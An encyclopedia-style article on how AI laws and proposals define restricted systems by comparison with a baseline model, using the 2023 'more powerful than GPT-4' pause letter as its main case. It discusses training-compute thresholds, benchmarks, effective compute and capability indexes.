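# Defining restricted AI systems by comparison with a named or leading model

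## How a definition by comparison works

Some laws and policy proposals on artificial intelligence define the systems they restrict by comparing them with another system. The best-known wording is "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Eight days after the release, in the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

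Anyone who had used ChatGPT had a rough idea of what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, but anyone enforcing it would have needed to know more. "Powerful" could refer to the computation that went into a system or to its test scores, and a system that took more computation can score lower than one that took less. "More" could mean by any amount or by a clear margin. The name GPT-4 also does not specify a date. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after its release, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the system behind a name may be better this year than it was last year. The phrase also leaves unclear who makes the comparison, which could be the laboratory that wants to train the new system, a regulator or an outside tester.

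A definition by comparison has five parts. The **baseline model** is the model, or set of models, that a system is compared with to decide whether the rule covers it. The **metric** is the quantity compared. The **margin** is how far above or below the baseline a system must be to be covered. The **date of comparison** determines which version or generation of the baseline counts, and the **judge** is whoever measures and decides. A covered model is one that the rule applies to.

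The 2023 letter named only a baseline, GPT-4. The Institute soon suggested a metric, the total computation used in training, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Under a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI (2024), a model is "more powerful than GPT-4" if it has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 operations of training computation, or if people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. The first two tests use fixed numbers as proxies for GPT-4, so only the third makes a direct comparison. PauseAI also proposed that an international agency approve training runs.

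### Compute, benchmarks and open weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers (parameters, most of them called weights) and a procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The first and most expensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

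Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and an "order of magnitude" means a factor of ten. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at about 1.6×10^25 FLOP and describes it as similar to GPT-4. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, some thirty times as much. If these estimates are right, PauseAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is below GPT-4's training compute, so a model could use less compute than GPT-4 and still count as "more powerful than GPT-4".

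Lawyers like compute because it is a simple quantity and because developers can estimate it before a training run begins. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, weighs this advantage against compute's weakness as a proxy for capability. Someone still has to decide which compute to count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final training run, and by that count OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. If the experiments that led up to each model are included, GPT-5 probably used more.

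The main alternative is to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for this, such as a few hundred programming problems or exam questions. Benchmark scores are closer than compute to what lawmakers care about, but they have well-known faults. A model may have seen the questions during training. As Bengio and colleagues stress, abilities are also "jagged", so that a system excels at some hard tasks and fails at easier ones, which makes any single score doubtful. Nor can anyone run a benchmark on a model that does not exist yet. This may not matter much for a rule about releasing models, but a rule about training them, like the pause that the letter called for, requires a judgement before the model exists. That is presumably why PauseAI wrote of capabilities "expected" to exceed GPT-4's.

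Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, complicate both metrics. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that they create a loophole in any rule based on compute, because one developer can publish a model that stays below the threshold and another can train it further until the total exceeds it. Open-weight models are also often strong for their compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and calls both near-frontier. Neither figure is more than half of PauseAI's 10^25. One reason smaller models can do so well is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger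 "teacher" and gets much of the teacher's ability with relatively little compute. In late 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### Three families of definition

A **named-model definition** uses one identified model, such as GPT-4, as its baseline. This baseline stays fixed as the industry advances. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month. A baseline that only a handful of companies could reach in 2023 had become ordinary, at least in terms of compute.

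A **frontier-relative definition** compares a system with the most advanced models at the time, so the baseline rises as those models improve. The EU AI Act, for example, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. "Frontier AI" usually means almost the same thing. Some drafters delay the rise in the baseline by comparing a new system only with models that have been in use for a minimum period, such as 12 months.

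A **fixed threshold** is an absolute value, with no baseline model in the text. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set one at 10^26 operations of training compute. Many fixed thresholds still come from a comparison, made once when they were drafted. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the best models at the time of the order had used 5×10^25 FLOP or less, and 10^26 was attractive partly because it was a clear step above them. After that, the threshold changes only if someone amends it. The same paper recalls that American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s relied on a fixed number of operations per second, which the Clinton administration had to raise repeatedly because ordinary commercial machines kept exceeding it.

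The number of models a rule covers depends heavily on whether its threshold is fixed or relative to the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would fall above and below various thresholds. They projected the world's total spending on AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. For a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which about 30 public models had passed by April 2025, they expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For 10^26 FLOP, the range was 45 to 148, up from 2. For a frontier-relative threshold, which covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest training run so far, the median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year, with hardly any trend. The exact counts depend on spending forecasts that could easily be wrong. The difference in trend is more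 robust, because it follows from compute growing while the fixed thresholds stay the same.

### The rule in symbols

Write $m(x)$ for the value of the metric for a model $x$, $b$ for the baseline model and $d$ for the margin. The rule covers $x$ if

$$m(x) > m(b) + d.$$

In a named-model definition, $b$ is the same model at every date. In a frontier-relative definition, $b$ is the model with the highest $m$ among those released by time $t - L$, where $t$ is the date of comparison and $L$ is the lag. A fixed threshold replaces the whole right-hand side with a constant.

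Small changes to this formula affect which models it covers. With no margin and no lag, ">" covers only a model that beats everything released so far, and that model is no longer covered once it is released, because it becomes its own baseline. If the definition says "match or exceed", the sign is "≥", and the leading model stays covered until another model overtakes it. Whether the obligations still apply to an overtaken model depends on when the judge makes the comparison. The drafter can require a single comparison, when the developer trains or releases the model, or have it repeated every year.

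The margin can be positive, zero or negative. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler distinguish lines above the current frontier from lines that also include the frontier. They put Biden's order in the first group and the EU AI Act in the second. A line can also be set lower. For compute, $m$ is conveniently defined as the base-10 logarithm of the FLOP count, so that the margin represents a ratio of FLOP counts. The order-of-magnitude line that Kumar and Manning tested is then $d = -1$, or a tenth of the compute used in the largest run.

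A lag behaves much like a negative margin. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of a year ago is a fifth of today's, so a 12-month lag lowers the threshold as much as a margin of $\log_{10}(1/5)$, or about −0.7. The two differ when the pace changes. If progress stopped, the lag would make no difference after a year, while the margin would still cover models well behind the leader.

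### An invented example

The models in this example are hypothetical. Baseline model G took 2×10^25 FLOP to train and scores 60 on a benchmark. Two other models, P and Q, are on the market. A rule covers anything "more powerful than G", with a margin of zero.

| Invented model | Training compute (FLOP) | Benchmark score | Covered by compute? | Covered by score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (baseline) | 2×10^25 | 60 | – | – |
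| P | 5×10^24 | 70 | No | Yes |
| Q | 6×10^25 | 55 | Yes | No |

If the metric is training compute, the rule covers Q, which used three times as much as G, but not P, which used a quarter as much. If the metric is the score, the rule covers P but not Q. So the same four words restrict different products depending on the metric, which they don't specify. A rule that combines the metrics still has to specify whether a model must meet one test or both. It covers both models if either test is enough, as in PauseAI's text, and neither model if both tests are required.

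P has the same compute as gpt-oss-120B, so it is less contrived than it may look. Q is a model whose developer either spent heavily with poor results or built it before better methods were available.

A year later a new leader scores 90. Under the named-model rule nothing changes, and P is still covered by its score. A frontier-relative rule that covered only models matching the leader's score would have covered P while P was the leader, but now it would cover neither P nor Q. P's capabilities have not changed, so if it was dangerous before, it is still dangerous. With a 12-month lag, the baseline would still be P's own 70, and P would stay covered until the new leader had been out for a year. A margin of −20 points would also keep P covered, but only until a later leader scored above 90.

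### Why people choose comparisons

Defining restricted systems by comparison lets a regulator tell who is covered without first settling how dangerous the models are. Anderljung and colleagues instead based their definition on danger, describing frontier AI as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They acknowledged that someone would have to estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone knew whether the rule applied, and that no agreed scale exists for doing so. For this reason, some of the paper's contributors preferred a comparison. They would have defined frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for example by building models that use more training compute than any system already deployed.

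A comparison is also easy to explain. Hardly anyone has a sense of how much computation 10^25 operations is, but by the spring of 2023 a great many people had seen what OpenAI's chatbot could do and could imagine something stronger. A campaign can put a model's name on a placard. Comparisons are easy to explain partly because they leave out the other four parts, so they tend to become harder to explain as the drafting gets more precise.

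The most serious argument for defining models by comparison is that the definition can be written before anyone knows where danger begins. Models that surpass all earlier ones may have abilities that nobody predicted, which is a reason to examine them first. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* finds a precedent in American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of the substances that companies have manufactured in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs clearance, whether or not anyone suspects it of being harmful. The argument is weaker for models that only match the leader, because regulators have already had some chance to study the leader. A comparison also doesn't help if the danger turns out to lie below the baseline, among models that everyone already has.

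Anderljung and colleagues considered using as a baseline the most capable models that testing has shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Any model expected to perform worse than these is presumably safe too, so the rule would cover only models that exceed them. The baseline rises when evaluators clear a more capable model, and a company cannot raise it simply by releasing a stronger one. It is hard to predict whether a new model will perform worse, because it may use less compute and data than a cleared model and still surpass it through a better algorithm. The regulator would therefore have to distinguish trivial differences in design from risky ones, using information that is hard to interpret and that developers may regard as highly sensitive.

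## The 2023 open letter and its line at GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute's letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months the training of ...". The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, the Institute asked governments to impose a moratorium. Someone broke the embargo by sharing the text on social media, and the press had it by 29 March, when more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By early May the Institute counted 27,565 signatures.

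The pause applied only to training, so companies could go on selling GPT-4 and building products on it. The Institute even encouraged them to improve it, by refocusing research on making "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems more accurate, safe, interpretable" and so on. This exception conflicts with the line at GPT-4. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further until it made half as many mistakes, most people would have considered the result more powerful than the GPT-4 of March 2023. The pause would therefore have covered that training, even though the letter recommended making existing systems more accurate.

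The letter contains little argument for putting the line at GPT-4. The Institute cited two papers on GPT-4, one by Microsoft researchers with early access and one by OpenAI, as evidence that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It did not describe any ability that a system slightly above GPT-4 would gain. GPT-4 was the best model on the market at the time. A line there was appealing because people could keep everything they already had, and only more powerful models would be delayed.

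*In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, a WIRED article of 29 March, quoted an earlier draft of the letter that covered systems above GPT-4 "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". OpenAI told the magazine that it was not training GPT-5, and the Institute's final text omits that phrase, which had been the letter's only example of a system above GPT-4. Some journalists still gave examples, including in a Digital Trends headline that presented the letter as a call to pause GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

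### "Powerful", "giant" and "larger"

The letter's title refers to "giant" experiments, and its operative sentence refers to "more powerful" systems. A later paragraph describes the pause as a step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". The Institute also quoted, with approval, OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit "the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". So a reader could find power, size and compute all used as metrics in one page of text.

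The wording kept changing afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ of 31 March restated the call as a pause on "the training of models larger than GPT-4". The *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* sent to subscribers the same day (Akhil, 2023) used "large models" in the summary and "powerful models" a few lines later. By September, the institute was telling subscribers that it had asked for a pause on "large-scale" work.

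In early 2023 few people would have noticed a difference. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter left "power" undefined, but added that capability had tended to rise with a model's size and with the number of chips used to train it. The correlation was real, but the three metrics can still disagree. "Larger" normally refers to the number of parameters. For a language model, a standard approximation for training compute is

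$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with half of GPT-4's parameters and four times its training text would use about twice the compute. It would be smaller than GPT-4 and yet above it in compute, and whether it was more powerful would depend on other things too, such as the quality of the text.

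### Training compute as the answer

The Institute raised the objection to its own wording in its list of questions, one of which reads, in part, "we don't even know what 'more powerful than GPT-4' means". It replied that most researchers agreed that the total computation in a training run was currently "a good proxy for how powerful it is", and that a pause could therefore apply to runs above "some threshold".

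This was a fair description of the field in March 2023, and the word "currently" was prudent, since OpenAI's GPT-5 later used less training compute than its predecessor. But it did not include a number for laboratories to follow, and adding one would have turned the comparison with GPT-4 into a fixed threshold.

Outsiders could not have based that number on GPT-4's training compute, because OpenAI had not published it. OpenAI also left the model's size, architecture and hardware out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the omission drew a good deal of mockery. The news site Semafor heard from its sources that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training cost more than $100 million. Neither figure is enough to calculate the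 compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* later gave the usual public estimate of around 2×10^25 FLOP.

Estimates like this one are educated guesses. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, explains that developers often do not report compute directly. If a developer discloses the parameters and the amount of data, Epoch AI can multiply them as above. It can also work from press reports that give the type and number of chips and the length of the run. For some models it has neither. Its list of large models gives a "low-precision" figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which it inferred from the model's benchmark scores. This last method is a problem for the Institute's answer, because a compute figure derived from test scores can't be used as an independent check on which of two models is more powerful. Whoever derived the figure already assumed that scores and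 compute are correlated.

The comparison would have been easier if OpenAI had disclosed the kind of figures that Meta published for Llama 2 in July 2023. Meta stated that the largest version had 70 billion parameters and had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7×10^10) × (2×10^12), or about 8×10^23 FLOP, roughly 4% of the estimate for GPT-4. That put Llama 2 well below the line if the estimate was about right, but only OpenAI knew GPT-4's compute for certain. If Google had wanted to keep its next model just under that level, it would have had to rely on rumour, and with an error of a factor of two it could have crossed the line unintentionally.

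None of this would have mattered for a training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, because a rough estimate is enough when the margin is wide. Most of the trouble arises because the letter set no margin above GPT-4.

### Which GPT-4

On the day the letter appeared, "GPT-4" already referred to several systems. OpenAI finished the main training run in August 2022, seven months before the release. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Altman later said the company had waited six months before making the model public. During that time, OpenAI used human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. A tester whom OpenAI hired to look for dangerous behaviour used a version from before this training and got it to suggest assassinating people on a list. Microsoft put another early version into its Bing search engine in February 2023. OpenAI publicly released two variants in March, one of which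 could take in four times as much text at once as the other. The model could also process images, but most users could not use that feature until the autumn.

OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, released GPT-4 Turbo that November and GPT-4o in May 2024, and withdrew the original model from its API in October 2026.

How much the choice of GPT-4 version matters depends on the metric. In 2023 the later stages of training added little to a model's total compute, so all the early versions are nearly the same model by that measure, and the Epoch AI list does not give fine-tuned variants separate entries. But test scores and behaviour can change considerably between versions. Anyone judging by benchmarks would have needed a dated version of GPT-4 and rules for whether it could use tools and how much text it could read.

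### Objections at the time

Several well-known researchers criticized the letter on the day it reached the press, and Kahn collected their replies. Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer who then ran Landing AI, called a moratorium on progress beyond GPT-4 "a terrible idea". He thought AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food. He also thought nobody could realistically implement the pause unless governments enforced it, which he considered bad policy.

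Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejected the metric altogether. The Institute had cited her 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, *Stochastic Parrots*, in its first footnote. She replied that the harms came from the concentration of power in human hands, from systems that reproduce oppression, and from damage to the information ecosystem and the natural one, and never from AI being "too powerful". If she is right, no choice of baseline would help, because the rule would still sort models by how powerful they are, which is not the source of the harm.

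Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected existing models, including GPT-4, to do real damage as companies connected them to the internet through plugins and they made serious mistakes. A pause on training would not prevent this. He also suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate.

The Future of Life Institute answered both two days later. It agreed that AI systems "of any capacity" cause harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and pointed to its support for other laws that address them. It defended the line by arguing that systems were growing more powerful and nobody knew the upper bound. This position is coherent, since one can worry about present harms and still want to stop before unknown ones. But in taking it, the Institute conceded that GPT-4 does not mark the point where harm begins. The line marked only the limit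 of people's experience with AI in March 2023, and their experience at that limit was fairly thin, since the public had used GPT-4 for about two weeks.

Some signatories wanted the pause for that reason. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told WIRED that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers. He wanted people to gain some experience with how the current models could be used and misused before companies built the next one. The exact metric matters little for his purpose, because any obvious successor to GPT-4 would count.

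### Altman's reply

Altman responded on 13 April, telling an event at MIT by video that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also corrected the early draft's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5, saying that it was not and would not be for some time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he added that the company was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", which raised "all sorts of safety issues" that the letter had left out.

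Whether those other things fell inside the line also depends on the metric. Further training of GPT-4 does not add parameters, so it is outside the line under the "larger than GPT-4" wording. If the metric is training compute and the margin is zero, the same work is inside, because any extra training takes the total above GPT-4's. The Institute is very unlikely to have intended that, and even a small margin would exclude it. If the metric is test scores, the work is inside whenever it raises them. The letter's exception for improving existing systems would allow OpenAI to do the work in any case. Plugins and similar tools require little or no new training, so they are outside on almost every reading, although a chatbot that can browse the web and run code can do much that the model alone cannot.

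OpenAI probably did not cross the letter's line, since the Institute was aiming at large new training runs. If so, Altman's complaint that the letter missed the work on existing models was accurate. Narayanan had a similar complaint, which he meant as a warning about the industry. For Altman it was also convenient, because he could agree that there were safety issues without agreeing to stop anything.

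His denials also depended on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. In May he testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not training "what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months. OpenAI gave that name to a model released in August 2025, after it had sold GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A company could spend years training several systems more powerful than GPT-4 without breaking a promise not to train GPT-5.

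At the same event, Altman predicted the end of "giant, giant models" and said OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, as quoted in BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). A line based on size would have missed such progress. Meyer warned in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (2023) that building smaller models would not appease regulators. Altman's prediction was wrong about compute, which developers kept increasing, but right that other methods would matter more.

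### From March to September 2023

The six months ended on 22 September. The table sets out what is publicly known about the main candidates for a breach.

| Activity | More powerful by training compute? | More powerful by benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| Google trains Gemini | Probably, for the largest version | Yes, on most of the tests that Google later reported |
| OpenAI trains GPT-4 further | Only by a small addition | Probably, on some tests |
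| OpenAI adds plugins and a code-running tool | No | Yes, on tasks that need the tools |
| Anthropic releases Claude 2 | Undisclosed, probably not | On a coding test, but not on broad knowledge |
| Meta releases Llama 2 | No | No |
| Musk launches xAI | No model yet | No model yet |

Gemini is the strongest case. Google announced in May that the model was in training and released it in December. Outside estimates put the training compute of its largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, above GPT-4's. Google has not published the dates of the run, so Gemini's compute could have passed GPT-4's only after September, though this is unlikely. The only other model listed after GPT-4 on an Epoch AI chart of the cost of frontier training runs up to early 2024 is Inflection-2, which the start-up Inflection AI announced in November 2023. Inflection gave the model's compute as about 10^25 FLOP, half the estimate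 for GPT-4.

If someone had applied the line by benchmark, whether Anthropic had trained a system more powerful than GPT-4 during the pause would have depended on the benchmark. Anthropic reported in July that Claude 2 solved 71.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with the 67% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 in March. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Claude 2 scored lower than GPT-4. Narrow tests would have put specialised programs over the line, even though those programs were useless for nearly everything else. In 2023 researchers tried GPT-4 on ConceptARC, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and it scored below 33% in every category, while specialised programs reached 60% in most of them.

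The press judged the six months by a looser standard. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) accused Meta of having no interest in the pause, because it had spent the time releasing AI models and features, and accused OpenAI of ignoring it by enabling ChatGPT to hear and see. Both charges are weak under the letter's wording. Meta's best model was far below GPT-4, and the more powerful one it was reportedly preparing was still a plan. OpenAI announced the voice and image features in the last week of September, after the six months had ended, and GPT-4 could already process images before the letter. Gizmodo was right that the industry had not slowed down, but most of the acceleration was in products and in catching up, and the letter restricted neither.

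A limit set at the level of the leader's model holds back the leader but lets everyone else catch up. In March, the Institute responded to this concern by saying that six months was too short for others to catch up, which was correct for most of them. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July (Fortune, 2023). The letter did not prevent this, since a new company could spend the whole six months buying chips and hiring. Epoch AI's model projections list xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

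### Tegmark's assessment

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is president of the Institute, said in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." His main aim had been to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, and he thought the letter was an overwhelming success by that measure. He mentioned Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

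People tend to remember their goals as the ones they reached, and in March the Institute had called a pause by the leading companies its "central hope". But it could have hoped for a pause without expecting one. In June, when the outcome was less settled, Musk had already told a conference in France, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023). The vague line makes more sense if the letter was mainly a way to start a conversation, because people who disagreed about what was dangerous could all sign a sentence about GPT-4, while fewer of them might have signed one about FLOP.

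Tegmark's other remarks are harder to reconcile with the line. He told Albergotti that the Institute had asked for a pause only on "ever more gigantic models". But when Albergotti asked whether the trend towards smaller models was encouraging, he said it made everything scarier, because small models were not much less powerful. He argued that since the human brain runs on about 20 watts, it must be physically possible to match GPT-4 with vastly less hardware. The huge data centres of the time, he said, made up for bad software. If so, compute was a good proxy only while the software stayed bad, and a pause on gigantic models would eventually miss the models that worried him. He still favoured regulating large clusters of chips, because few companies make the chips and the sites are big enough to detect from space.

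### Why nobody paused

More precise wording would probably have changed little. If the Institute had written "no training run above 2×10^25 FLOP", Meta and probably Anthropic would have carried on, because they were below that level. So would OpenAI, which had no such run planned, if Altman told the truth. Google would have had to stop training Gemini, or at least its largest version. Google did not answer WIRED's questions about the letter, but there is no sign that it went ahead because it found the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" unclear. It had every reason to see that the signatories had in mind a flagship model built to compete with GPT-4.

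Competition explains Google's behaviour better. WIRED reported that Google had held back its language models over ethical concerns until ChatGPT and Microsoft's new search engine pushed it to rush out a chatbot. The Institute believed that the laboratories might privately welcome a pause but felt pressure to keep training, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Each company would then have needed assurance that the others had stopped, and the letter did not explain how anyone would verify that.

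No government stepped in either, though the letter had asked for this. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) published statements from signatories. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to revealing enough about its models. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, said of the power to steer and halt AI development that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". The lack of an enforcer is hard to separate from competition as a reason no pause happened, since an enforcer would have allowed rivals to stop together.

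The wording had smaller effects. Altman could easily correct the false claim about GPT-5 and fairly criticize the lack of a metric. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with AI developers, although he objected more to its moral tone, which he called "virtue signaling", than to its definition. Because the definition was vague, nobody can show, even now, that any company crossed the line during the six months.

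The wording would have mattered much more if the industry had been willing to pause. Companies that had agreed to stop at GPT-4 would have needed to know GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI would have had to disclose it or let an auditor measure it. The companies would also have had to settle whether OpenAI could keep improving GPT-4 itself. The letter never led to negotiations on these points. By September, Aguirre was telling Axios that the best hope of slowing AI down was a summit the British government had scheduled for November. A British minister described the summit as "aimed specifically at frontier AI".

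## Measuring which of two models is more powerful

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute said that training compute shows how powerful a system is. Compute has since become a poor measure, because models trained with very different amounts of it can now perform about equally well. Researchers have therefore turned to measuring performance directly, usually by combining many benchmark scores into one number. The resulting scales mostly produce the same ranking for models that are far apart, but they often rank the leading models differently. This is a problem for any rule whose baseline is "the most advanced model".

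### Where training compute fails

In early 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which by public estimates took at least 25 times as much training compute as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, R1 scores 139.7 and Grok 3 scores 139.1. A compute threshold between the two would restrict Grok 3 but not R1, although their measured abilities are practically the same.

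Over longer periods, algorithmic progress is the main reason compute is an unreliable guide to ability. Developers find better architectures, training data and procedures, so the same ability takes less compute each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which drew on more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

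**Effective compute** corrects for this. It is the compute that a developer would have needed to reach the same ability with the methods of a reference date. If $C$ is a model's actual training compute, $t$ the number of months since the reference date and $h$ the halving time, then

$$E = C \times 2^{t/h}.$$

The baseline in this example is GPT-4, released in March 2023 and trained with about 2×10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, used about 5×10^24 FLOP, a quarter as much. With a gap of $t = 29$ months and a halving time of $h = 8$ months, the multiplier is $2^{3.6}$, or about 12, so the newer model's effective compute is about 6×10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's. But $h$ is uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it. A halving time of 14 months gives 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about the same as GPT-4's, while one of 5 months gives 2.8×10^26 FLOP, fourteen times GPT-4's.

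The formula also applies an average to every developer. R1 and Grok 3 came out a month apart, so they get nearly the same multiplier and the gap between them stays almost unchanged. One could give each model its own multiplier based on its performance, but effective compute would then be a capability score in different units, and nobody could calculate it before the model exists.

Distillation causes a similar problem. If a developer uses 3×10^24 FLOP to train a student model on the outputs of a teacher that took 3×10^26, the student's official total is 3×10^24. A regulator could add the teacher's compute, but then every small model with a large teacher would count as a large model, even if it performed poorly. Developers who distil another company's model through its public interface also usually don't know how much compute the teacher took.

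Training compute also omits the compute that a model uses while answering. Since late 2024 most leading models have been "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and longer reasoning tends to improve the result. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model with the same number of parameters. The "Thinking" version has an ECI of 144.8, and the "Instruct" version, which answers directly, has an ECI of 139.0. Some of that difference comes from extra training, but that training would help little if the model could not take longer to answer.

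*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up, calls compute thresholds at best an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. It objects that they can miss small models with harmful abilities and swamp evaluators with large, harmless ones. Using the thresholds as a filter before closer examination solves only the second problem, because nobody examines the models below the threshold.

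### Dominance

If capability is the metric, the strictest way to compare two models is to require that one of them do at least as well on everything. Let $s_i(x)$ be the score of model $x$ on task $i$. Then $x$ **dominates** $y$ if

$$s_i(x) \ge s_i(y) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad s_j(x) > s_j(y) \text{ for some } j.$$

Anyone who accepts the tasks and the scores has to accept a ranking based on dominance, because no weighting of the tasks can reverse it. But dominance gives only a partial ordering, in which many pairs of models are unranked.

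Two of the strongest models of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each outscored the other on some tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra led by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks. Fable 5.1 led on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects.

Newer models often do worse than their own predecessors on some tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored six points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis' overall index. But it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, and solved 68% of the problems in DeepSWE, a programming test, compared with 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

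Dominance also becomes rarer as testers add tasks. If two models were equally likely to win each of $n$ tasks, and the results were independent, the chance that either dominated the other would be $2^{1-n}$, which is a half for two tasks and about 0.2% for ten. Real results are correlated, so the true chance is higher, but it still falls with each added task.

When a new model is better than the baseline at some things and worse at others, a drafter can write the rule to cover it or exempt it. A rule that covers only models that dominate the baseline will miss most new models near the frontier. A rule that covers every model the baseline does not dominate will catch most of them, but also specialised programs that beat the baseline at one thing.

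### How an index ranks every pair

A capability index removes the gaps by letting points on one task make up for points on another. The simplest kind is a weighted average,

$$I(x) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

A weighted average of benchmark scores ranks any two models or ties them exactly, but the ranking depends on the weights. For example, version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, from September 2026, gave Terminal-Bench 4.0 a weight of 10%, so Astra's 7.1-point lead on that benchmark added only 0.7 points to its overall lead. Fable 5.1 made up the difference on other benchmarks, and both models scored 53. If their unrounded scores were equal, removing Terminal-Bench and rescaling the other weights would have put Fable 5.1 ahead by about 0.8 points.

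On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.2 of its index, with Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. By 9 September the two were level, because the company had since moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench and replaced a simulated banking test with one on business workflows.

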